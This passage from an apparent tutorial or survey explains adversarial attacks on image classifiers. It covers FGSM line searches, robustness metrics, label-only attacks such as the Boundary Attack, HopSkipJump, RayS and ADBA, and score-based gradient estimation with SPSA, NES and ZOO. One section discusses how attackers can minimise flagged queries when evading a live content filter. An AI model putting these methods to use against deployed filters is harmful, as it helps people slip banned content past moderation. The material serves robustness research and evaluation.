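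Many of these predictions may go to images on which the attack fails. Suppose a tester runs the 1,000-step search on 100 images, and the attack succeeds at the 115th step on 90 of them and never succeeds on the other 10. The successes take 10,350 predictions and the failures 10,000. A model that resists the attack therefore takes more predictions to test. Lowering the cap to 0.3, with a spacing of 0.001, reduces each failure to 300 predictions.

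The file format limits useful precision. In an 8-bit image, the three toy pixels have levels 153, 51 and 102 on the 0-to-255 scale. The fine grid's answer of 0.115 is 29.3 levels. Saving the perturbed image rounds each change to 29 levels, and the prediction returns to "cat". A search over whole levels succeeds at the 30th, or 0.118, and saving does not alter the result. This search tests at most 255 candidates, about a quarter of Foolbox's default number, and no storable image on this path changes the prediction with a smaller perturbation.

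Foolbox 2 uses bisection for its iterative attacks, which compute a new gradient at every small step. The documented default is 20 bisection steps. A run of its projected gradient descent attack takes up to 40 iterations, so 20 runs need at most about 800 gradient calls, while trying 1,000 sizes one by one could need 40,000. A grid is practical for FGSM because each new candidate takes only a forward pass.

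### Batches

Graphics processors classify many images at once much faster than one at a time. According to HdM Stuttgart (2020), a university blog that calls the search the "Minimal-Step method", an attack on a batch raises the step and repeats only for the images that do not yet have the desired label.

Suppose a batch contains three images that first succeed at steps 3, 12 and 40. The batch needs 40 rounds because the last image succeeds at step 40. If the program removes each image once it succeeds, it makes 3 + 12 + 40 = 55 prediction calls, the same number as three separate searches, but takes less time. A simpler program that passes all three images through the network in every round would make 3 × 40 = 120 calls.

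Captum has a setting that batches several steps for one image, which can raise the number of predictions. With ten candidates per forward pass and a spacing of 0.01, the three-pixel search tests 0.01 to 0.10 in one pass and 0.11 to 0.20 in the next. It finds the success at 0.12 after two passes, but it evaluates 20 images, eight of them with larger steps than needed. Running Foolbox's whole grid in a single pass would take 1,000 predictions where 115 are enough. This may still be the quickest option on a fast processor with spare capacity, but an outsider who pays for each query would prefer to test the steps in order.

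### Why bisection can miss the smallest success

Bisection assumes that there is only one crossing: every step below the threshold fails, and every step above it succeeds. The linear example meets this condition. A network may not. Take a margin along the direction of

m(ε) = −(ε − 0.1)(ε − 0.3)(ε − 0.6)

At ε = 0 the margin is 0.018, so the model classifies the original image correctly. Between 0.1 and 0.3 the margin is negative and the attack succeeds. The attack fails between 0.3 and 0.6, then succeeds again above 0.6.

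Bisection on the interval from 0 to 1 starts at 0.5, where the margin is 0.008 and the label is correct. It discards everything below 0.5, including the stretch from 0.1 to 0.3. It then tests 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and returns 0.602 after seven predictions. More predictions only bring the result closer to 0.6. The label does change at 0.602, so the result is an adversarial example, but the perturbation is six times as large as necessary.

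A grid with a spacing of 0.01 returns 0.11 after 11 predictions, because the margin at 0.10 is exactly zero. With a spacing of 0.001, it returns 0.101 after 101 predictions.

Bisection does worse on the third margin in the first table, 0.4 − 3.5ε + 7ε², which is negative only between 0.177 and 0.323. The model predicts the correct label at the upper end, ε = 1, and at the midpoint, 0.5. A program that treats a direction as harmless when the attack fails at ε = 1 reports no adversarial example, but the grid with a spacing of 0.01 finds one at 0.18.

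A grid can also miss the first successful stretch, as bisection does. With a spacing of 0.35, its first two candidates on the margin m(ε) are 0.35 and 0.70, which lie on either side of that stretch. The grid is certain to land in the stretch only if its spacing is smaller than the stretch's length, here 0.2. Nobody knows this length in advance for a real network, so even a fine grid gives the first success among the steps tested, which may not be the first on the path.

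The two methods can be combined by using a coarse grid to find an interval in which the label changes and bisection to narrow it. With a coarse spacing of 0.04, the search on m(ε) fails at 0.04 and 0.08 and succeeds at 0.12. Six halvings then reduce the interval from 0.08 to 0.12 to a width of 0.0006. This takes nine predictions and gives a more precise result than the fine grid does with 101. The three-pixel classifier also needs nine, since its threshold lies in the same interval. The combination still misses any successful stretch that falls between two coarse steps, so the tester's choice of coarse spacing limits how wide a missed stretch can be.

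Some libraries let the user choose between linear and binary search. Captum offers both and uses linear by default. The documentation of Foolbox 3 lists two versions of an attack that fades an image towards grey, one with 1,000 linear steps and one with 15 bisection steps. Fifteen halvings divide the range into 32,768 parts, so the second version is much more precise if there is a single crossing, but it is subject to the error described above if there are several.

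### The smallest step in one direction

Even a perfect search finds only the smallest successful perturbation along s. For a linear model with two classes, s is the best direction under an L-infinity limit, as the previous section showed, but with three classes it may not be.

Take a linear classifier of two-pixel images in which "cat" leads "dog" by 0.8 and "fox" by 1.4. If the attacker adds a to the first pixel and b to the second, the leads become

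- over dog: 0.8 + 4a + 4b
- over fox: 1.4 − 10a + b

Darkening both pixels reaches "dog" with the smallest step. The lead over "dog" shrinks by 8 per unit of step size, so it reaches zero at 0.8/8 = 0.1. The smallest step that reaches "fox" is 1.4/11 = 0.127, which brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The smallest L-infinity perturbation is therefore 0.1.

FGSM uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which mixes these routes by weighting each wrong class by its probability, rather than comparing them. The model gives "dog" a probability of about 0.26 and "fox" about 0.15, but the score for "fox" responds so strongly to the first pixel that "fox" determines the sign of the gradient's first component. The gradient is about (0.39, −1.21), and its sign vector (+1, −1) leads to "fox". The lead over "dog" does not change along this direction because the effects of the two pixels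 cancel. The search returns a value just above 0.127, however fine its grid.

So the result is an upper bound on the minimum perturbation ρ(x), and more predictions cannot bring it below 0.127, though a second gradient could. If the attacker targets "dog", the gradient of that label's loss gives the direction (−1, −1), and the search finds 0.1. Trying both wrong labels takes two gradient calls and two sets of predictions. For a 1,000-class model, trying every wrong label would take 999 gradient calls, but the attacker could try only the few with the highest scores.

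In this example, the single-direction answer is 27% too large. The example is linear and has only two pixels, so we can't use this figure to estimate the gap for typical networks. The gap for a real network depends on how much its gradient changes between the original image and the boundary.

### Empirical robustness

ART turns the results of an attack into a score for the whole model, which Nicolae and colleagues call *empirical robustness*. For each image xᵢ on which the attack succeeds, it takes the size of the perturbation and divides it by the size of the image. The score is the average of these ratios:

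ER = (1/|I|) · Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖, summed over i in I

where xᵢ′ is the perturbed image, I is the set of images on which the attack succeeded and |I| is their number. The norm is the one that the attack used, if it used one, and L2 otherwise. For the three-pixel image, whose largest value is 0.6, ART's search with a spacing of 0.01 gives 0.12/0.6 = 0.20 in the L-infinity norm.

Nicolae and colleagues describe the score as the average minimal perturbation an attacker needs. That holds only if the attack searches for a minimum. With fixed-step FGSM, every successful perturbation has nearly the same L-infinity size, which is the step the tester chose. At a step of 0.25, the three-pixel image contributes 0.25/0.6 = 0.42, so the choice of step has doubled the apparent robustness without any change to the model.

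Dividing by the brightest pixel value also makes a model look more robust on dark images. The same step of 0.12 would score 0.40 on an image whose brightest pixel is 0.3. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, since almost every digit has a pixel close to 1, but it could matter when comparing two collections of photographs.

The average leaves out failures, which is its most serious weakness. Suppose the search succeeds on all 100 test images for model A, with an average ratio of 0.10. For model B, it succeeds on only 10 fragile images, with an average ratio of 0.02, and fails on the other 90 at every step up to the cap. The averages make B look less robust than A, although B withstood the attack on 90 of the 100 images. Raising the cap can reverse the order, because some of those 90 images then enter the average with large ratios.

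Reporting the success rate beside the score would reveal the problem. One could also report the median and treat each failure as larger than any success. Model B's median would then lie above the cap, whatever the exact values are. This works unless the search succeeds on exactly half of the images, because the median then falls between a success and a failure.

Foolbox reports absolute distances, scaled by the range of pixel values, so it avoids the dependence on brightness. But the default distance in version 2.3 is the mean squared difference between the two images. For an unclipped sign step this equals ε², so a step of 0.115 is reported as 0.0132. The choice of distance changes the reported number but not which step the search selects, because a longer step along the path never reduces any of these measures.

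### One name for several procedures

Foolbox included the search from its first description in 2017. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* for version 1.8 documents the same series of increasing steps for a related attack that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Version 3, a redesign that Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* dates to a journal publication in 2020, removed the search from FGSM. The attack's only option of its own is now whether to start from a random point near the image, and the user supplies the step size when running it. To get the old result, a user must run several sizes and keep the smallest that succeeds.

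Other libraries also use the name for the fixed step. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, sets a default of 8/255, and Captum's *Robustness* defines FGSM as a one-step method with a given ε. On the three-pixel image the differences look like this:

| Software and settings | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox 2.3, defaults | Search in steps of 0.001 up to 1 | Success at 0.115 |
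| Foolbox 3, step of 0.03 | One step | Failure |
| ART, search on, increment 0.01, cap 0.3 | Search in steps of 0.01 up to 0.3 | Success at 0.12 |
| ART, search off, step of 0.25 | One step | Success at 0.25 |
| Torchattacks, default | One step of 8/255 | Failure |

All five runs attack the same model with the same gradient, and a paper could call each of them "FGSM". The two failures and three successes are consistent because the threshold is 0.1143 in every run. A reader who sees only "FGSM succeeded" or "FGSM failed" cannot work that out.

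Rauber and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They ask users to report the images, the attacks, any settings that differ from the defaults, the definition of success, the distance measure and Foolbox's version number, because a new minor version may change benchmark results. Nicolae and colleagues promise consistent results only while ART's major and minor version numbers stay the same. A version number identifies the search's defaults, but a reader without the old documentation also needs the spacing and the cap. The spacing shows how far a reported 0.12 may lie above the threshold, and the cap shows whether a failure means that the model withstood a barely visible change or the complete replacement of the image.

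## The Boundary Attack: small perturbations from predicted labels alone

Once minimal-perturbation FGSM has computed a direction from the gradient, its line search needs only predicted labels. An attacker without gradients can run the same search but must find a direction some other way. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, and compared it with the FGSM search in Foolbox, which the same three people wrote.

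### A random walk towards the original

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. FGSM works in the opposite direction, starting at the original image and moving away until the label changes. The Boundary Attack's starting image is random noise in an untargeted attack and a real image of the target class in a targeted one.

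At each step, the attack moves the image in a random direction, keeping it at the same distance from the original, and then takes a small step towards the original. If the predicted label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it returns to the previous image and tries another random direction.

The three-pixel classifier from the earlier sections labels the original image, (0.60, 0.20, 0.40), a "cat". The attack's walk might reach (0.40, 0.50, 0.60), a "dog" at a Euclidean distance of 0.41 from the original. The candidate (0.40, 0.45, 0.60) is 0.38 away and still a "dog", so the attack accepts it. The candidate (0.50, 0.45, 0.55) is only 0.31 away, but the model labels it a "cat", so the attack rejects it. The smallest successful L2 perturbation here has length 0.175, so the walk can still get closer to the original.

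The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways step. It also shortens the inward step when too many inward moves fail, and it has converged when the inward step is close to zero.

The attack needs many predictions because each one shows only whether a candidate worked, and most random directions help little. In a photograph with 150,528 input values, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the best one is typically about 1/388. The result is still an upper bound on ρ(x). In ten runs on one image, the attack ended at two clearly different perturbations of similar size.

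### The comparison with FGSM

Brendel and colleagues used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a nine-layer convolutional network for each, and 250 ImageNet photographs with three standard networks. They also ran DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both compute many gradients per image. For each image they divided the squared L2 norm of the perturbation by the number of input values, and they reported the median:

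| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM search | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

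The Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than FGSM on all five networks, and they were close in size to those found by the two stronger gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square change per input value was 0.0050 for FGSM and 0.0024 for the Boundary Attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of passes through the network differed far more. On 20 images with ResNet-50, DeepFool averaged 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini-Wagner about 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack made 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes. The paper gives no count for FGSM.

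### How far the table can be trusted

The paper describes FGSM as a search for the smallest ε at which o + ε · g is adversarial, where o is the original image and g is the gradient. This formula has no sign function, so read literally it describes the L2 version of the attack. The description probably omits the sign function by mistake, because the experiments used the FGSM implementation in Foolbox 0.10.0, and Foolbox treats the version without signs as a separate attack.

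If the attack did take signs, the L2 measure put it at a disadvantage, because the sign step suits an L-infinity limit. For a linear model whose gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the squared L2 norm of the sign perturbation is π/2, or about 1.6, times the smallest possible. This factor would be larger if a few pixels dominated the gradient. The gap on CIFAR-10 was a factor of 4.5, so the choice of norm probably explains only part of it.

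The ImageNet figures for FGSM may also reflect the spacing of the search grid rather than how small its perturbations could have been. FGSM's median on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50 is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is 0.001 squared, and 0.001 is the first step in the default grid that Foolbox's later documentation describes. If version 0.10.0 used that grid with no finer second pass, at least half of the photographs changed label at the first step tested.

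The grid matters less on CIFAR-10. The median is 0.005 squared, which corresponds to the fifth step, so the median threshold would lie between 0.004 and 0.005. Even 0.004 squared is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, almost three times the Boundary Attack's result.

On the same reading, FGSM appears to have needed one gradient call and one prediction call for the median photograph on ResNet-50, with a root-mean-square change of 0.001. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions to reduce that change to 0.0003. The reduction matters for measuring robustness but not for uploading a picture, because a change of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the FGSM image as an ordinary 8-bit file would restore the original.

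### Networks without a usable gradient

The Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels, so it can still work when the gradient is useless. *Defensive distillation* is a training method that pushes a network's probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanishes. FGSM failed on the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The Boundary Attack's median squared perturbation rose only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, where the L2 norm grew by a factor of about 1.5. Distillation had disabled the gradient attack without making the networks much more robust.

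Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities, whose gradients they could not access. Most of the perturbations were much larger for these models, with a root-mean-square change of 3% to 10% of the brightness range.

### From a million predictions to thousands

The Boundary Attack learns nothing about direction from the candidates it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use these failures too. Their attack, HopSkipJump, first bisects to reach the boundary. From there it tries B small random moves u₁, …, u_B and sets φ to +1 for each move that gives a wrong label and −1 for each that gives the correct one. The average

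v = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B

estimates the direction that leads most directly into the wrong class. The attack steps along v, bisects back towards the original and repeats, with B starting at 100 and growing slowly. In the L-infinity version it steps along the sign of v, which amounts to an FGSM step with an estimated gradient, taken at the boundary.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, had already turned the problem into one of minimising a continuous function. Their Opt attack measures the distance to the boundary along a direction, then adjusts the direction to reduce that distance. It runs a separate line search for each direction, whereas minimal-perturbation FGSM measures the distance once, along the gradient's sign.

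Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. These are the median perturbations for untargeted attacks:

| Predictions | Boundary, L2 | Opt, L2 | HopSkipJump, L2 | Boundary, L-infinity | Opt, L-infinity | HopSkipJump, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 | 0.262 | 0.287 | 0.057 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 | 0.234 | 0.271 | 0.017 |
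| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 | 0.030 | 0.248 | 0.007 |

FGSM's median on ResNet-50 in the 2017 table corresponds to an L2 norm of 0.39 and, if the attack used the gradient's signs, an L-infinity norm of about 0.001. After 20,000 predictions, HopSkipJump's perturbations were still about twice as large in L2 and about seven times as large in L-infinity. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different photographs, but it suggests how much a single gradient helps an attack on an undefended network.

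Targeted attacks need more predictions. After 20,000, HopSkipJump's median L2 norm was 10.95 when it had to reach a particular wrong class.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, report that the number of predictions per ImageNet photograph fell from about a million in the Boundary Attack paper to tens of thousands and then a few thousand. They point out that the perturbation does not shrink while an attack like HopSkipJump is estimating a gradient. Their attack, SurFree, does not estimate a gradient and uses its predictions to try more directions.

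SurFree starts from a misclassified image at distance D from the original and picks a random direction at right angles to the line between them. It rotates the image around the original by an angle θ towards that direction and shortens its distance from the original to D cos θ, so a successful rotation of 20 degrees shortens the perturbation by 6%. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of rotation, one angle gives the closest misclassified point. The attack tries large angles on both sides, and when one gives a misclassified image, it refines the angle by bisection. Maho and colleagues report that SurFree's perturbations shrink faster than those of competing attacks over the first few hundred to a thousand predictions.

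### RayS: finding the signs by trial

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) narrows the search to directions in which every entry is +1 or −1. FGSM's direction is one of these if no derivative is zero. RayS starts with +1 everywhere, flips some of the signs, and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary.

On the three-pixel classifier, brightening every pixel never changes the answer. Darkening every pixel gives "dog" at a distance of 0.24, and RayS then flips one pixel at a time:

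| Direction | Answer at the best distance so far | Best distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, −1) | cat | 0.240 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | dog | 0.114 |
| (−1, +1, +1) | cat | 0.114 |

RayS first tests each new direction at the best distance so far, which takes one prediction. If the model predicts "cat", RayS drops the direction, assuming that the label changes only once along each line. If the model predicts "dog", RayS bisects to find the new threshold. It ends with the same direction FGSM uses, (−1, +1, −1), after about two dozen predictions, including the line searches. FGSM needs one gradient call to find it.

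One pass of flipping a photograph's pixels individually would take at least 150,528 predictions. RayS therefore flips the whole image first, then halves, quarters and progressively smaller blocks. This works because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients.

Comparing distances can also give a better direction than the gradient. In the previous section's three-class example, the gradient's sign led to "fox" although "dog" was closer. RayS would find "dog" because it measures the distance to the boundary instead of relying on the loss.

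Chen and Gu allowed 10,000 predictions per image and counted a success when the L-infinity norm fell below a fixed limit:

| Model | Limit | RayS: median predictions | RayS: success | HopSkipJump: median predictions | HopSkipJump: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.3 | 47 | 100% | 154 | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.031 | 343.5 | 99.8% | 714 | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 296 | 99.8% | 183 | 19.9% |
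| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 370 | 98.9% | 362 | 23.7% |

The medians include only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's median of 183 on ResNet-50 covers only the easiest fifth of the photographs. Its 19.9% success rate is also hard to reconcile with its own paper, where more than half of the perturbations were below 0.05 after 5,000 predictions, though different settings may explain the gap. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) gives a fairer comparison. On a ResNet-50, RayS needed 328 predictions to reach a median L-infinity norm of 8/255 (0.031), and HopSkipJump needed 3,591.

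RayS can also expose networks that only seem robust. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 72.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent and 44.5% under RayS with up to 40,000 predictions. But on a network with standard adversarial training, projected gradient descent was slightly stronger, leaving 51.1% accuracy compared with 54.0% under RayS.

### ADBA: comparing directions without measuring them

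RayS needs about ten predictions for a bisection accurate to 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of them by comparing two directions without finding the threshold for either. It tests both directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better. If both do, ADBA tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one.

Suppose the best distance so far is 0.24 and two new directions have thresholds of 0.11 and 0.17. Both directions succeed at 0.24, but only the first succeeds at 0.12, so ADBA keeps it after four predictions and records 0.12 as the new best distance.

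Four is also the expected number of predictions per comparison under simple assumptions. If the trial distance is the median of the likely thresholds, each direction has an even chance of changing the label. If the two thresholds are also independent, exactly one direction succeeds half the time, so a comparison takes an average of two trials, each with two predictions. Wang and colleagues measured 3.4 to 3.9 predictions per comparison.

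With a limit of 0.05 on ResNet-50, this version of ADBA needed a median of 273 predictions and succeeded on 99.3% of images, while RayS needed 721 and succeeded on 98.8%. Chen and Gu reported 296 for RayS with the same architecture and limit. Wang and colleagues used newer weights for the network, which probably explains the difference.

### Budgets of hundreds, and what they buy

Recent attacks use fewer predictions by starting from a better direction. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) take the gradient's sign from a different network and bisect along it on the target, much like minimal-perturbation FGSM, then refine the perturbation further. They report about five times the success rate of competing attacks when limited to 100 and 250 predictions. The attack does not rely on labels alone, because it computes many gradients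 on the other network, though none on the target.

The attack that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* needs no second network. They argue that RayS-style flipping gradually approximates the gradient's sign, and they also bound the chance of finding a good sign vector by random guessing. If the constant in their bound is 1, it takes about 15 trillion guesses to have an even chance of finding a sign vector whose cosine with a CIFAR-10 gradient is at least 0.1.

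Their attack, DPAttack, builds its first direction from the spatial frequencies in the image itself, which takes no predictions. On ResNet-50 this direction reaches the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS's starting direction and 0.354 for ADBA's. DPAttack then flips patches that follow the starting pattern, where RayS and ADBA flip blocks of equal size. The table shows success rates on 200 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity limit of 0.05:

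| Budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of predictions has fallen from 1.2 million to about a hundred, but the perturbation has grown. A limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, is 50 times FGSM's median step on ResNet-50 in the 2017 comparison and about 160 times the root-mean-square change that the Boundary Attack finally reached. Part of the reduction in predictions comes from better algorithms, such as HopSkipJump, which beat the Boundary Attack at every budget in the table above. The rest comes from stopping much earlier.

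All the attacks in this table are untargeted. *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on the harder problem of finding a good direction towards a chosen class.

### When some predictions are riskier than others

A total also treats every prediction alike. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for an attack on a live filter, such as one that blocks forbidden images on a social network. An upload that passes the filter has little effect on the attacker, while one that the filter flags can get their account suspended. They propose the formula

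cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all predictions, Q_flagged counts those that return a forbidden class, c₀ is the basic cost of a prediction and c_flagged is the extra cost of being caught. In their tests on ImageNet, they treated the original label as the forbidden class. RayS made 244 flagged predictions out of 328, and HopSkipJump 1,789 out of 3,591. The Boundary Attack, which they ran until its median L2 norm reached 10, made 3,843 out of 4,555.

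This changes which line search is best. Suppose a filter blocks "cat", each prediction costs 1 and each flagged one costs another 100. With the gradient's sign as the direction, the three-pixel classifier gives:

| Line search | Predictions | Flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0 in steps of 0.01 | 12 | 11 | 1,112 |
| Bisection between 0 and 1 | 7 | 3 | 307 |
| Falling from 1 in steps of 0.01 | 90 | 1 | 190 |

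The rising search, which Foolbox and ART use, does worst here because every step before the first success returns "cat". The falling search does best, even though it makes the most predictions, because it stops at the first "cat". But it finds the outermost place where the label changes, which may be much farther out than the innermost.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the line searches in existing attacks to trade flagged predictions for harmless ones in this way. Their version of RayS uses 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged predictions and 2.1 to 3.4 times more harmless ones. HopSkipJump benefits much less, because it uses over 90% of its predictions for random moves around the boundary, and about half of those are flagged regardless of the line search. Their version of HopSkipJump cuts flagged predictions by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but uses 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless ones, so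 it is worthwhile only if an attacker would accept roughly 1,000 harmless predictions to avoid one flagged prediction.

The total is a reasonable measure for researchers testing their own network, who face no such risk. For attacks on other people's systems, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both the total and the flagged count, so that readers can decide how heavily to weight flagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) develops a general framework for untargeted label-only attacks in which some queries count more than others.

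## Estimating the gradient's sign from a model's scores

An attacker who sees a model's scores can use them to estimate the gradient, take its signs and run FGSM without a backward pass.

### One pixel at a time

The simplest estimate nudges each pixel up and down and compares the two losses:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 for pixel i and 0 everywhere else, and h is a small number. This is a two-sided *finite difference*, which takes two predictions per input value. The whole gradient therefore takes 2d predictions, which is 1,568 for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception v3 accepts.

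The one-sided version compares every nudge with the original image and takes only d + 1 predictions, but curvature can give its estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the loss along one pixel is 0.36 + 0.1t − 8t², where t is the change in brightness. The derivative at t = 0 is 0.1. With h = 0.05, the one-sided estimate is −0.3. The two-sided estimate is exactly 0.1, because the squared term is the same on both sides and cancels.

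A smaller h would also reduce the error, but an outsider can't always use one. The smallest change an 8-bit file allows in a pixel is one level, or 1/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If a photograph's score changes by 0.01 per unit of brightness in that pixel, a change of one level changes the score by about 0.00004. A service that rounds its scores to three decimals will usually hide that difference.

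Bhagoji and colleagues ran FGSM with finite-difference gradients in 2017. If every estimated sign is correct, the perturbed images and the success rate are the same as with the exact gradient, and only the number of predictions differs.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) describes two ways Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the number of predictions needed. The first estimates derivatives along the principal components of the data, the directions in which images vary most. The second puts pixels into random groups and estimates one derivative per group. With groups of eight, the 299-pixel photograph needs 67,052 predictions instead of 536,406.

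Grouping makes the direction worse, because every pixel in a group moves the same way. If the eight derivatives in a group have equal magnitudes and random signs, they partly cancel, and the group gives on average only 27% of the increase in loss that eight separate signs would give. Groups of neighbouring pixels should lose less, since their derivatives are often similar. Square tiles of 13 by 13 pixels, with a separate group for each colour channel, would cut the count to 3,174.

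### How many signs does an attack need?

In a linear two-class model it is easy to calculate what a wrong sign does to the perturbation. Let p be the share of the gradient's L1 norm that lies in pixels whose sign the attacker has right. Those pixels push the loss up and the others push it down, so the gain per unit of step size is (2p − 1)‖g‖₁. The threshold step therefore grows from ε* to

ε* / (2p − 1)

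With p = 0.75, the attack still works but needs a step twice as large. With p = 0.5 it gains nothing.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested this tolerance in real networks. They computed the true gradient, kept the signs of the 30% of entries with the largest magnitudes, and set the other signs at random. FGSM with these partly random signs still made networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet misclassify about 70% of the images that they had classified correctly. If gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% hold about 58% of the L1 norm, and the contributions of the random signs roughly cancel, so a linear model's threshold step would rise by a factor of 1.7. But an attacker without the gradient doesn't know which entries are largest, and estimating the signs of a randomly chosen 30% would raise the threshold step by a factor of 3.3.

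The step sizes in this experiment were also large: 0.3 on MNIST, 12 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. A poor direction can succeed when the step is many times larger than would be necessary in the best direction.

### Random directions

Instead of nudging one pixel, an attacker can move all of them at once in a random pattern. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, built an attack from SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. It draws n random vectors v₁, …, v_n whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

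ĝ = (1/n) · Σ vᵢ · (f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)) / 2δ

where f is the margin and δ is the size of the test move. Each vector takes two predictions, whatever the number of pixels. The attack then changes the image to lower the margin and repeats the whole estimate at the new image.

For the three-pixel cat-and-dog classifier, the true gradient of the margin is (2, −1, 0.5). Along the random vector (+1, +1, −1), the margin rises at a rate of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the first estimate is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), with two wrong signs. Along (+1, −1, +1), the rate is 3.5, which gives (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1.5, 1.5), which has all three signs right after four predictions, compared with six for two-sided differences. But the second vector was a lucky draw. If it had been (−1, +1, +1), the average would have been (1.5, −1, −1.5), and the third sign would still be wrong.

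Each entry of a single estimate is the true derivative plus an error, which is the sum of all the other pixels' derivatives with random signs. If all d derivatives have the same magnitude, this error is typically about √d times as large as the derivative itself. Averaging n estimates divides the error by √n. With n = d, the error is typically as large as the derivative and about 84% of the signs are right, which rises to about 98% with n = 4d.

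Random directions therefore don't save predictions when the attacker wants a complete estimate. On MNIST, 784 of them take 1,568 predictions and leave roughly one sign in six wrong, whereas nudging each pixel separately takes the same number of predictions and can get every sign right. The advantage of random directions is that the attacker can stop after 20 or 200 predictions and already have a slightly useful direction for the whole image. Their effect on the score is also easier to measure. In the linear model of a photograph with 150,528 equal weights, a random pattern typically changes the score 388 times as much as a nudge of the same size to one pixel.

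*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) works in nearly the same way but draws the entries of each vector from a normal distribution. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) goes back to estimating derivatives for individual pixels, one or a small batch at a time. It changes those pixels immediately before moving on to others, so it never needs a complete gradient.

### SPSA, NES and ZOO compared

Uesato and colleagues ran all three attacks on undefended networks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SPSA reduced a network's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% after 2,048 model evaluations. All three attacks reduced accuracy to 0% within 32,768 evaluations.

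ImageNet took far more. The network was a ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy, the test set was 100 photographs, and the L-infinity limit was 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

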